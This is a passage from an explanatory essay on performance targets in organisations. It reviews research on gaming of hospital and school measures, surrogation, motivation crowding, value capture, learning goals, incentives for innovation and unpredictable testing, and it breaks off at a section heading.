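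This finding and the reports of ambulances queuing outside hospitals can both be right. Bevan and Hood collected inspectors' reports and surveys of doctors, which establish that some hospitals used these tactics, while Kelman and Friedman tested whether the tactics were common or serious enough to show up across the country. A few hospitals may have behaved badly while most simply got faster. The tactics may also have faded after about 2004, when Bevan and Hood's evidence ends. Extra staff count as gaming only if they leave when the measuring stops, because a lasting increase in staff is the kind of change the target was meant to produce.

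Official figures exaggerated how well hospitals were doing. According to the 2004–05 figures, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. In a survey two years earlier, 69 percent had said so. If the two surveys are comparable, patients noticed a real improvement, though a smaller one than hospitals reported.

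Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye went further and asked whether the target saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018, later published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*), they studied the unusually large number of patients who left English emergency departments just before four hours. They estimated how long these patients would have stayed without the target from the parts of the distribution that it shouldn't have affected. The target shortened their stay by about 20 minutes. It also led doctors to give them more tests and treatment in the emergency department and to admit more of them to a ward, which ends the measured wait but costs money.

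Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 percent, although an auditor who saw only the bunching at four hours and the extra admissions might well have called it gaming. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, reduced deaths. They base this on which patients benefited and how crowded the hospitals were, but describe this evidence as suggestive. The finding that patients benefited is stronger than the explanation for it, because deaths are much harder to manipulate than waiting times.

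### Telling gaming from improvement

When an organisation reports that it has met a target, the principal can't tell from the report which of Bevan and Hood's four possibilities is true. All may be well, the organisation may have neglected unmeasured work, it may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. Every study above needed further evidence to decide between them.

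Researchers often start by looking for a spike in results just inside a threshold, since results should vary smoothly on either side of it if nobody is gaming the measure. A spike shows that people care about the threshold, but not whether they changed the work or only the record. The emergency departments had a spike too, and their patients really were leaving sooner. To tell which happened, researchers need a second source that isn't tied to rewards, such as a patient survey, a supervised retest or the number of deaths.

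They also need to follow people who may have dropped out of the measure. Counting only bypass patients would have made the New York report cards look successful, and counting only new appointments at the eye clinic would have missed the people who went blind.

Courty and Marschke propose a more general method in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008). It requires data on both the measure and the goal, from before and after the measure began to count. If people game the measure, it should become less closely related to the goal, as in the models of the previous section. They found evidence of this in a public organisation. But the relationship can also weaken without gaming. If nearly every centre improves until it places 90 percent of its trainees, the remaining differences will be mostly noise, and the measure will predict the goal less well.

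High stakes alone don't explain why gaming is heavy in some cases and light in others. English ambulance services and emergency departments were under the same star ratings in the same years, with the same threat to managers' jobs. Stakes also seem to drive improvement as well as gaming. The ambulance target had existed for years before the ratings attached consequences to it. *Do surgeons strategically select patients*, a 2012 review on the blog Healthcare Economist, concludes that surgical report cards affect both the quality of care and the selection of patients only when they are public.

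How people could influence the number seems to matter more. Ambulance services recorded their own times and classified their own calls. Job centres picked the date, salespeople could use a discount to move a deal, and teachers had the answer sheets. Surgeons could hardly hide a death, but they could decline a patient. An emergency department has much less choice about which patients arrive, and many people can see how long a patient has been there. In the Chinese factories, too, quality suffered where managers could not trace a defect to the worker who made it.

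How well the target matches the underlying goal also matters. Treating emergency patients faster is good for most of them, so the easiest way to meet the four-hour target was often useful, whereas a software company gains almost nothing when a deal closes in March instead of April. Hospitals that could improve also had less need to cheat than staff in Atlanta or the veterans' hospitals, whose targets were out of reach.

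Many people who could game a measure don't. Most Chicago teachers could have changed answers and didn't, and in the English studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed a measure. One London hospital twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government could act. Bevan and Hood worry that such honesty doesn't last if people see colleagues get better ratings by gaming the measure.

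These comparisons rest on about a dozen cases, and researchers tend to study places where they already suspect gaming, so the comparisons can't show how common gaming is overall. Opportunities for gaming are also hard to identify in advance. Courty and Marschke argue that staff who work with a measure every day will always know more ways to influence it than the officials who designed it. For example, the Department of Labor discovered how centres could use the 90-day period only after granting it.

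## Can the score replace the goal in people's minds?

Most of the salespeople, surgeons and job-training staff who gamed their measures presumably knew they were doing so, and would have stopped if it no longer benefited them.

Changing the reward may have much less effect on someone who has come to treat the score as the goal. If the education authority abolished its bonus for arithmetic, a teacher who now thinks a high class average is the same as good mathematics might keep drilling and wonder why the authority had stopped rewarding good teaching.

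Outsiders can rarely tell whether people have confused the score with the goal or are knowingly gaming it. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many products it sold to each one. Its staff may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. Michael Harris and William Tayler's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019) attributes this to surrogation. But an employee who opens a fake account to keep her job surely knows that she hasn't built a relationship with the customer. Surrogation seems more plausible among managers, who could watch the count rise and believe that customers were becoming more loyal. To find out what people believe, researchers have to change the reward and see how those people respond.

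### Experiments on surrogation

The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri called any figure that conveys information about something else a surrogate. From this, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the word surrogation for the mistake of treating a measure as if it were the goal. They explained it with the psychological concept of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager who should ask whether a new returns policy will make customers more satisfied instead asks whether it will raise the satisfaction score. This substitution is most likely when the goal is hard to grasp, the number comes readily to mind and nothing prompts her to check.

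In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic aim were more likely to treat that measure as the strategy than managers whose pay depended on several. Pay alone doesn't explain this, because the tendency persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even after they changed it so that favouring the measure cost people money.

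Using several measures may help here partly because managers have to weigh one against another, which Ridgway saw as a drawback. A manager who sees satisfaction scores rise while repeat purchases fall has to ask what the two numbers were supposed to measure.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) examined whether managers surrogate less when they help to set the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy did, but to the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it without making the choice didn't help. So a staff meeting on what good mathematics teaching involves might do little for the teachers at our school unless they also got to decide something. This remedy is hard to use widely, since most people in a large organisation can't choose its strategy.

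The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley designed an experiment that separates gaming from surrogation unusually clearly. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes how he asked experienced chess players to look at positions from games and bet on who would win. Each position came with its material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. The engine score is a better guide because it takes both into account. In one game, a side was ahead by 4 on material and by 4.34 on the engine score. In another, material was level but one side was ahead by 4.36 on the engine score. A good player should bet about the same amount on both. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games where a side was winning through material, minus the average bet on games where it was winning through position.

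The players judged ten positions in each of three phases. They first bet for themselves, then on behalf of a boss, then for themselves again. The boss divided a bonus among four players after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards or the results. All the players wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half knew the boss would read them.

Players whose boss would not see their reasons became more biased toward material in the second phase. That is gaming, or close to it, since a bet on a positional advantage would have looked foolish to someone who saw only the material count. But they still favoured material in the third phase, when they had nobody to impress and would have earned most by betting as well as they could. Players whose boss would read their reasons bet much the same way in all three phases.

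Bentley argues that people dislike acting against their own beliefs. A player who has spent ten games betting on material for her boss's benefit can ease the discomfort by deciding that material matters more than she had thought. Consistent with this, he found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency. Habit may also have contributed, because the third phase came straight after the second. Under either explanation, people can start out gaming a measure knowingly and end up believing in it, so if a principal waits a few years to scrap a bad bonus, the behaviour may continue without it.

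Both groups of players put their reasons into words, so doing that was not enough to protect them. The groups differed in whether the person judging them would read those reasons. Strategic Finance recommends short written reports alongside performance figures, and gives the example of an IT help desk that judged technicians by the number of requests they closed. The technicians picked easy requests, and hard ones sometimes waited for weeks. Once technicians could explain that they had spent the day on a difficult problem, they no longer felt they had to pick the easy ones. The reports take time to write and read, though, and they can help only if the boss takes them seriously.

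Some experiments that report surrogation can't distinguish it from self-interest. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine that they ran a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water, all within the acceptable range, which traded cost savings against water quality. Half the workers received a fixed sum worth $5, and the other half received a fifth of the savings. On a nine-point scale of how far they put savings first, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the group that shared the savings averaged 6.98. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible made no significant difference. Akinyele counts the difference between the pay groups as surrogation, but a participant who knew that cleaner water was better would also have chosen the cheaper treatment if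 it paid her more. Without a later round in which the bonus disappears, we can't know which participants had lost sight of the goal.

### Does it happen without a reward?

*Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure led managers to surrogate (treat the measure as the goal) even when their pay didn't depend on it. This experimental result supports Ridgway's warning about purely informational measures. An authority that publishes the June averages "for information only" may still change what its teachers think good teaching is.

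The same paper found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* looked for signs of this in the brain and found that regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategies. Greater brain activity and slower answers were associated with less surrogation. This correlation doesn't establish that telling people to think harder would help, and in the experiments above, neither deliberating about strategy nor writing down reasons was enough.

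A general preference for numbers may contribute. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people who made choices about hiring, donations and policy. When one quality was given as a number and another in words, people tended to favour the option that was better on the number. A head teacher choosing between two applicants, for example, might favour the one whose strength was given as a score. The researchers attribute this to a feeling that numbers are easier to compare, and people who were more comfortable with numbers were more likely to show the bias. They may have given the number too much weight without mistaking it for the goal, but a principal who wants both qualities would be no better off.

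Measurement systems that leave managers some flexibility may reduce surrogation. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested this with decisions about new products. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. Flexibility may matter less in a stable business because the measures still fit the strategy well enough.

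In a field study of 27 executives and middle managers, Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton found that senior executives designed dashboards, screens of key figures, so that the managers below them would surrogate, or treat the figures as the strategy. Those managers thought good dashboards improved their performance. This fits Courty's model, in which a local manager does well to maximise a weighted total without knowing the reasons for the weights. But the managers were judging their own performance, and people who had lost sight of the strategy would find it hard to notice any harm to it.

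Nearly all this evidence comes from short experiments in which people made decisions for an imaginary organisation or an unfamiliar boss. Years of experience might protect a real teacher, since she can see for herself when a child with a high score doesn't understand fractions. But years of looking at average scores each June could also make her forget what she used to look for.

### When a reward weakens other reasons to work

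A reward can also change how much people care about the work itself. Economists call this *motivation crowding*, because the outside reward crowds out reasons people already had. The psychologist Edward Deci tested for it in 1971, using the same before, during and after design that Bentley later used. He had 24 students solve puzzles in three sessions and left each student alone for an eight-minute break in every session, with magazines to read if they preferred. Half the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session. In the third session, when they were no longer paid, these students spent less of the break on puzzles than they had in the first, while the others spent slightly more.

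In the best-known field experiment, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, a few dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine about three months later.

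The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested an explanation in which the parents' values never changed. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty was small, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

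Payments can have a similar effect. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same economists paid 160 students a fee to take a 50-question test. Students who received only the fee averaged 28.4 correct answers, while those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 at 1 shekel per correct answer and 34.1 at 3 shekels. The larger payments raised scores, as economists' models of pay predict, but the tiny payment lowered them considerably.

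Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce people's interest in a task. They found a small negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found much more harm. They looked at how long people carried on with an interesting task after the reward ended. Rewards for taking part reduced that time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28, while praise increased it by 0.33.

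Much of the dispute was over which tasks to average together. Deci and colleagues objected that the earlier analysis mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and people can hardly lose interest in a task that never interested them. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments that separated the two. They agreed that tangible rewards can do harm when the task is interesting and the reward depends only loosely on performance. But they found that rewards tied to how well people did, the kind most relevant to performance pay, were often harmless or even helpful.

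The experiments measured what people did after the reward had stopped, whereas most employers go on paying, so even the larger estimates don't imply that paying people makes them work less. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled 40 years of research on performance itself and found that people who enjoyed their work performed better whether or not they also had incentives. Enjoyment predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, but the reverse was true for quantity.

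Crowding is easy to confuse with surrogation because both can outlast the reward. A teacher whose motivation has been crowded out may still understand exactly what good mathematics teaching is, but she no longer does it for its own sake, so she does less of everything when the bonus ends. A teacher who surrogates may work as hard as ever, but to raise the score instead of to teach well. If the authority started paying the bonus again, it could restore some of the first teacher's effort, but it would only confirm the second teacher's belief that the score is the goal.

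### Value capture

In the surrogation experiments, the goal belongs to someone else, usually an employer. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) considers what happens to people's own values. The paper begins with a relative who went on a long holiday in Europe with two friends. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step total. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to rank steps above everything else.

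He calls this *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. An institution or device offers her a simple version of them, usually with a number attached, and she lets that version take over her decisions without adapting it to her own life. John and Shelley presumably cared about their health, and perhaps about feeling well enough to enjoy a holiday. The Fitbit gave them a simpler goal, a step total such as 10,000.

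Nguyen distinguishes this from responding to an incentive. A lecturer who chases citations because she needs a permanent job still has her own idea of good research, and may return to it once she has the job. A lecturer whose values have been captured thinks she has done good research because many people have cited it. His account also draws on Espeland and Sauder's work on law schools. Before the magazine rankings, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because schools differed in their aims. Afterwards, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

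His objection would hold even if nobody cheated and the measure were fairly good. An institution needs numbers that thousands of people can collect in the same way and add together, so it leaves out whatever depends on context. These requirements make sense for a statistic but have little to do with what would make a particular person's life go well. People who adopt the number also stop adjusting their values when they notice, for example, that they are bored or lonely.

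Nguyen doesn't object to scores as such. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argued that players take on a goal they don't really value, such as getting a ball through a hoop, because they enjoy the struggle to reach it. They can drop the goal when the game ends and choose another game if they dislike this one. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scoring is so often delightful in games and deadening in institutions. Part of his answer is that a game designer chooses the points to make the activity absorbing, whereas an institution chooses them to make people easy to compare. An employee also can't set aside her performance rating the way a player can set aside a game's score.

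The holiday story is an illustration, so it can't show how common value capture is. John and Shelley may have had a doctor's warning, or they may not like opera much. Bentley's method would at least help here. If they took off their Fitbits for a month and still turned down dinner to walk, they would look more like people who value walking.

Simple shared numbers also let outsiders question officials and help strangers cooperate, which rich, personal values can't do. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials often turn to quantification when outsiders don't trust their judgment, because a fixed rule for counting leaves them less room to favour their friends. A parent who knows nothing about teaching mathematics can see that her child's school averages 41 and a similar school nearby averages 70, and can ask the head teacher why. Without the number, the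 head can answer that education is too subtle for outsiders to judge. Likewise, patients, doctors and ministers in England could argue over the four-hour target without first agreeing on what good medicine is.

People's own values are not always better than those expressed in an official measure. A doctor's subtle sense of good practice may include seeing the patients she likes first, and a step count may prompt someone who had always thought of himself as active to move more.

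Nguyen accepts that large institutions need such measures, and the accountability argument doesn't require anyone to adopt them as personal values. A head teacher can publish the June average, answer for it to parents, and still judge her own lessons by whether children understand them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people can work with a number every day without coming to treat it as the goal. The experiments suggest that many can't without help, though the chess players whose boss would read their reasons mostly could.

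## What is lost when people no longer interpret the goal themselves?

A teacher can know that the score is not the goal and still stop asking what the goal requires. Suppose the education authority tells teachers only that every child should be able to work with fractions by age eleven. Before a teacher can act on this, she has to decide what it means for her class. She knows things the authority doesn't, such as that a third of the children learned a different method at their last school. She may also find that the authority has framed the task badly. If its lesson plans put a topic before the one it depends on, she will notice when the lesson fails and may tell someone.

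If the authority instead gives her a target of 70 on the June paper, she no longer needs to ask most of these questions. The authority then makes less use of what she knows and is less likely to hear that its plans are in the wrong order.

But interpreting a goal takes time, and two teachers may reach different answers, one of which may be wrong. An authority that knows exactly what it wants gains little by having two hundred schools work it out for themselves. The loss from precision should therefore be largest when the people doing the work know something important that the authority doesn't, or have to discover something nobody knows yet.

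### Correcting the task itself

Most researchers who study performance take the task as given and ask how well people do it. But a clerk who follows a faulty procedure perfectly may do more harm than one who follows it badly. In *Task Revision* (1990), Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked when people correct the task itself, for instance by fixing a faulty procedure or an outdated job description.

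Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph supposedly meant for a brochure promoting their business college. The paragraph contained grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Staw and Boettger told some students to do their best and gave others the explicit goal of correcting either the grammar or the content. The students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error.

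Perhaps the students with a narrow goal never saw the other errors. Ordóñez and colleagues compare the result to a study in which people counted how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball in a video. Many failed to notice a man in a gorilla suit who walked into the game and pounded his chest. But a student told to correct the grammar may instead have noticed a factual error and assumed that checking facts was somebody else's job.

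A principal would need to respond differently in each case. If people see the error but think it is not their business, adding "and tell us if anything else looks wrong" may be enough. That will help much less if they are concentrating so hard on commas that they don't take in what the sentences mean.

The explicit goals in this experiment named a kind of error to correct and didn't depend on a score or bonus. So a principal can lose the benefit of people's judgment just by stating a goal narrowly, even without measuring anything. It may also lose help it didn't ask for. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who focus hard on a specific goal may do less to help their coworkers.

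### When people have to find a method

A target can also hinder people who don't yet know how to reach it, as it did in the air traffic control experiment. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, tested this with a task that students could approach in many ways. In the first of three experiments, 34 students predicted the share prices of 100 companies from three pieces of information about each. Some had to do their best, and others had to come within $10 of the actual price. The second experiment, with 88 students, added easier targets of $20 and $30 and a target that tightened from $30 to $10 during the task. The third, with 30 students, repeated the first but changed the formula that linked the information to the prices.

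Students with specific, difficult targets searched more for a strategy but predicted less accurately. The extra searching doesn't fit the idea that a precise target makes people stop exploring, but these students may have explored badly. If the information predicts prices only roughly, even the best rule will sometimes miss by more than $10, and a student who changes her rule after every miss never learns how well any one rule works.

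Later researchers asked whether people would do better with a target for what they learn. A *learning goal* asks someone to find a certain number of ways to do a task well, while an *outcome goal* asks them to reach a certain result. For a new lecturer, an outcome goal might be an average student rating of 6 out of 7. A learning goal might be to find five to seven ways to improve her classes, such as learning students' names or explaining difficult material memorably.

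Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, compared the two with 170 business students who each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 "years". The students began with 7 percent of the market and could make decisions in ten areas, including pricing, advertising and alliances with other firms. Five strategies worked well for the first eight years. Then the government deregulated the industry, those five became less effective, and cutting costs and forming alliances worked best.

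All the students knew that market share was what counted. One group had to do their best to increase it, another had to reach 21 percent, and the third had to identify and use at least six strategies for increasing it.

| | Do your best | Reach 21% | Find six strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59 | 61 | 50 |
| Average market share, year 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Average market share, year 8 | 6.0% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
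| Average market share, year 13 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| Students who reached 21% | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Average time spent | 95 minutes | 91 minutes | 102 minutes |

Only one of the 61 students aiming for 21 percent reached it. The students with the learning goal did significantly better than both other groups. They also requested more information about customers and the industry, which seems to explain part of their advantage.

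However, students given the learning goal were also told that thinking about strategies leads to better results, and that six was a difficult but attainable number. The other groups received no such advice, so some of the difference may come from the advice rather than the type of goal.

The experiment doesn't show that a vague goal is better than a precise one either. The difference between "do your best" and the 21 percent target could be due to chance, and the most successful goal included a number. Students told to do their best also requested slightly less information than those with the market share target, so the vague goal didn't make them more curious.

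How people respond to a vague goal seems to depend on their attitudes to work, which the students had described in a questionnaire two weeks earlier. Among those told to do their best, students who liked difficult tasks they could learn from tended to win more of the market (a correlation of 0.28). Those who mainly wanted to prove their ability, or to avoid looking bad, tended to win less (−0.36 and −0.37). Among students with the 21 percent target, none of these attitudes was significantly related to performance. A principal that leaves a goal open therefore relies more on the character of whoever interprets it.

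Learning goals can also waste time. Seijts and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Winters and Latham in which a learning goal worked best on a complex task but harmed performance on a simple one, where people already knew what to do. *Performance Effects of Motivational State*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that people did better when trying to master a task than when trying to show their ability, but that this advantage may be limited to fairly complex tasks. The studies it covered varied people's frame of mind and did not necessarily ask them to find a set number of strategies.

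Some of the benefit attributed to learning goals may come from how specific they are. Schmidt (2008), in *Learning and Performance Goals*, objected that researchers had repeatedly varied a goal's content and its specificity at the same time. To separate their effects, an experiment also needs a group with a vague learning goal, such as "find some good strategies". Seijts and colleagues did not include such a group.

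Ordóñez and colleagues object that, in practice, a manager often can't tell whether a task is complex enough to need a learning goal, and even when she can, she has to decide how much learning to ask for. Asking for six strategies made sense in a simulation whose designers had fixed which strategies would work.

Adding a learning goal to an existing target is also risky. In *Working Harder, Working Smarter, or Doing Both?*, Woodwark (2015) interviewed people about how they understood such combinations and then ran an experiment, both using a complex business simulation. People focused on the outcome and treated learning as secondary, whatever goals they had. They performed best with a combination that explicitly put learning first.

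If the principal already knows which activities lead to good results, it can set precise goals for those activities. Clark and Gill found in field experiments that college students who set goals for completing particular study tasks completed more of them and did better in the course. Goals for performance in the course had only a small effect. Goals about technique had the largest effect in sport too, according to *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*. But coaches already know a good deal about swimming technique, such as keeping a high elbow, and a company entering a new market may not have comparable knowledge of which activities lead to good results.

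### Rewarding early results

People who try a new method often do worse at first, so their willingness to try one depends on when the principal judges them. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone whose job includes finding better ways to do it. The best scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success.

Suppose a teacher has a class for three terms, with a test at the end of each. With her usual way of teaching fractions, the class passes half the time. She has thought of a new way, which has a 30 percent chance of being so good that the class always passes and a 70 percent chance of being useless, so that the class always fails. One term is enough to find out which, and she can then go back to her usual method if necessary. If she never tries the new method, the class passes 1.5 tests on average. If she tries it in the first term,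 the average is 1.6:

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.6

The authority would like her to try it. Whether she does depends on how it pays her:

| How the authority pays | Average bonus, usual method | Average bonus, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each test passed | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| The same, but it dismisses her if the class fails the first test | $1,000 | $900 |
| $1,000 for passing the first test, nothing later | $500 | $300 |
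| Nothing for the first test, $1,500 for each later pass | $1,500 | $1,950 |

Under the first scheme, a teacher gains slightly by trying the new method, but it is riskier, so she might not try it if she dislikes risk. If she could lose her job after the first test, she is better off keeping the method she knows. Only the last scheme gives her a strong reason to experiment.

The example also helps explain why a principal might reward early failure. A class is more likely to pass the first test if its teacher has tried nothing new, so a bonus for passing encourages her to stick to familiar methods. But the authority can't reward failure alone, because she could earn that bonus by not teaching. It has to tolerate failure at the start and offer a large reward for success later.

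According to Manso, people also need job security, timely feedback and an employer who sticks to a long-term pay plan. The authority can therefore keep testing the children every term, so that the teacher quickly learns whether the new method works, but it must not judge her on the early results. But Austin's warning applies, because she may not believe the authority's promise to ignore the first test.

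For company executives, the scheme could combine stock options that they can't use for years with a "golden parachute", a large payment if they lose their jobs. In this model, such payments are partly meant to reward failure.

Manso and Florian Ederer tested the theory in an experiment published in 2013. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could fine-tune the recipe and price they had inherited from the previous manager, or move to another location and change the product completely. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that one group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, so early mistakes did not reduce the third group's pay.

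The third group explored more than the other two and was more likely to discover a better strategy. Its members did better than people on a fixed wage, who also had nothing to lose by experimenting but gained nothing if it worked. Exploration was therefore highest when pay depended on a precisely measured result, but only from the later part of the game. In further versions of the experiment, the threat of dismissal discouraged exploration, and a golden parachute reduced this effect.

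Mistakes are easy to correct when experimenting with a lemonade stand, because every round produces a clear profit figure within minutes and the conditions stay the same. A pharmaceutical company may wait ten years to learn whether an idea was good, and the people who had it may have left by then.

### Foreign aid

Government agencies face a harder version of the problem, since they may never get a figure as reliable as profit. The political scientist Dan Honig studied foreign aid in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018). Some aid agencies let their field staff decide how to run a project, while others hold them to measurable targets set at headquarters. Suppose an agency wants to help a health ministry work better and sets a target for the number of ministry officials trained. A field officer may see that most trained officials leave for private jobs within months, and that the ministry's main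 problem is late salaries. She can address that problem only if headquarters lets her change the project.

Honig built a database of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies and compared how successful their evaluators judged them to be. Projects generally did worse in unpredictable countries, but the decline was smaller at agencies that gave their staff more autonomy. Staff judgment was also more valuable when results were hard to measure accurately. A distant official can check whether a road exists much more easily than whether a ministry has become more competent, so targets do less harm in road building. Honig also compared American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa to see how staff made decisions.

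Autonomy was not randomly assigned to these agencies. An agency with excellent staff may trust them with more autonomy and also get better results. That alone wouldn't explain why autonomy helped most in unpredictable countries, unless good staff also matter more there, which is possible. The results also rely on the agencies' own evaluations, and evaluators may be more lenient toward projects that started with loose aims.

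### The case for clear goals and constraints

People with too much freedom may not know where to begin, and a limit can lead them to ideas they would otherwise have missed. In 2019, Oguz Acar, Murat Tarakci and Daan van Knippenberg reviewed 145 studies of how constraints, such as tight budgets and rules, affect creativity and innovation. They concluded that moderate constraint tends to help and too much does harm.

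But many of these constraints work differently from a performance measure. An engineer designing a medical scanner for a tenth of the usual price still has to work out what makes a scanner useful to a rural clinic. She wouldn't have to work that out if her employer judged her by the number of designs she submitted.

Clear goals can also encourage creativity directly. In some of the goal-setting experiments that Schweitzer and colleagues summarise, people listed creative uses for an object, and those with specific, difficult goals did better than those with vague ones. A long list is not necessarily an original one, but in 1991 Christina Shalley found that people produced more creative solutions when they had a goal for creativity itself. If a principal wants new ideas, asking for them explicitly may work better than leaving the goal vague.

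The evidence that vague goals lead to poor performance comes mainly from short tasks. In *Goal Clarity, Criticality and Performance*, Anderson (2013) gave 214 students no goal, a vague goal or a highly specific one, and found that clearer goals improved performance. Anderson also varied how critical the task was. Students with a highly specific goal did worse when the task was more critical, but this made no difference to the other students.

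Strong rewards for a narrow definition of success can lead people to produce more novel work. In *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) ran a field experiment with a large life sciences company, comparing a contest in which the best innovation won all the money with one in which the ten best shared the same total. The winner-takes-all contest produced significantly more novel innovations, and teams responded to the type of prize much more than individuals did.

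This fits Manso's theory better than it may seem to. When ten entries win prizes, a safe idea that comes seventh still wins one. When only one entry wins, a safe idea is worth little, so people lose little by trying something unusual. The entrants also had to work out for themselves what a good innovation would be, which they wouldn't have had to do under an hourly output target.

The two bodies of evidence therefore overlap less than the disagreement suggests. Vague goals did worst in tasks where the experimenter already knew what a good answer looked like and people mainly had to produce more of it. Precise targets did worst when people had to notice a mistake in their instructions, learn an unfamiliar market or run a project in a country that managers at headquarters didn't understand. Even in the simulated phone market, though, people did best when someone clearly told them to look for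 strategies but left them to find out which ones worked.

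## When does it pay to keep people unsure how they will be measured?

Students preparing for an exam usually know the syllabus but not the questions. If they knew the questions, many would learn the answers and little else. Because they don't know them, the safest plan is to study the whole syllabus, even though the examiner will test only part of it.

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended using unpredictable tests to choose civil servants. He argued that candidates who can't guess which part of a subject will come up have to treat every part as equally necessary, which leads to the "maximization of the inducement afforded to exertion on the part of learners". Bevan and Hood made a similar proposal for English hospitals in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes their call for "more randomness in the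 assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". Some of the tricks that Bevan and Hood reported depend on advance notice. For example, a hospital can't bring in extra staff for the week when officials measure its waits unless it knows which week that is.

This kind of opacity need not make the goal less clear. The education authority can tell teachers exactly what children should learn and hide only which parts the June exam will cover. But some people may give up if they don't know what will count, and others may want more pay to make up for the uncertainty.

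### When to announce the questions

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing to catching speeding drivers. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. Keeping the locations secret may make drivers slow down everywhere, but if patrols are so few that a fine is very unlikely, drivers may not slow down at all.

A test involves the same choice. Suppose the syllabus has ten topics and the June paper covers two. Knowing a topic that comes up is worth 10 to a child, and learning any topic takes effort, measured on the same scale. If the authority announces the two topics, she learns them as long as each takes less than 10, and ignores the other eight. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a one in five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth only 2 on average. She then learns all ten topics if each takes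 less than 2, and none if each takes more.

| Effort needed to learn a topic | Topics learned if the authority announces the two | Topics learned if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that whoever sets the incentives should concentrate them on a few things for people who find the work hard, so children who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires. The cost of testing also matters because it limits how many topics the authority can test. If the authority could afford to test six of the ten topics and kept secret which six, learning each topic would be worth 6, and the second child would learn all ten.

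Most classes contain both kinds of children. If half the class is of each kind, children learn an average of five topics when the tested topics are kept secret and two when they are announced, but under secrecy half the children learn nothing. With these numbers, the authority would do better to announce one topic and draw the other at random from the remaining nine. Each hidden topic would then be worth about 1.1, so the first child would still learn all ten topics, and the second would learn the announced one.

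In this example, secrecy helps only because the authority can't test everything. If the June paper covered all ten topics, both children would learn all ten whether or not the authority announced them in advance.

### A coin toss over which test counts

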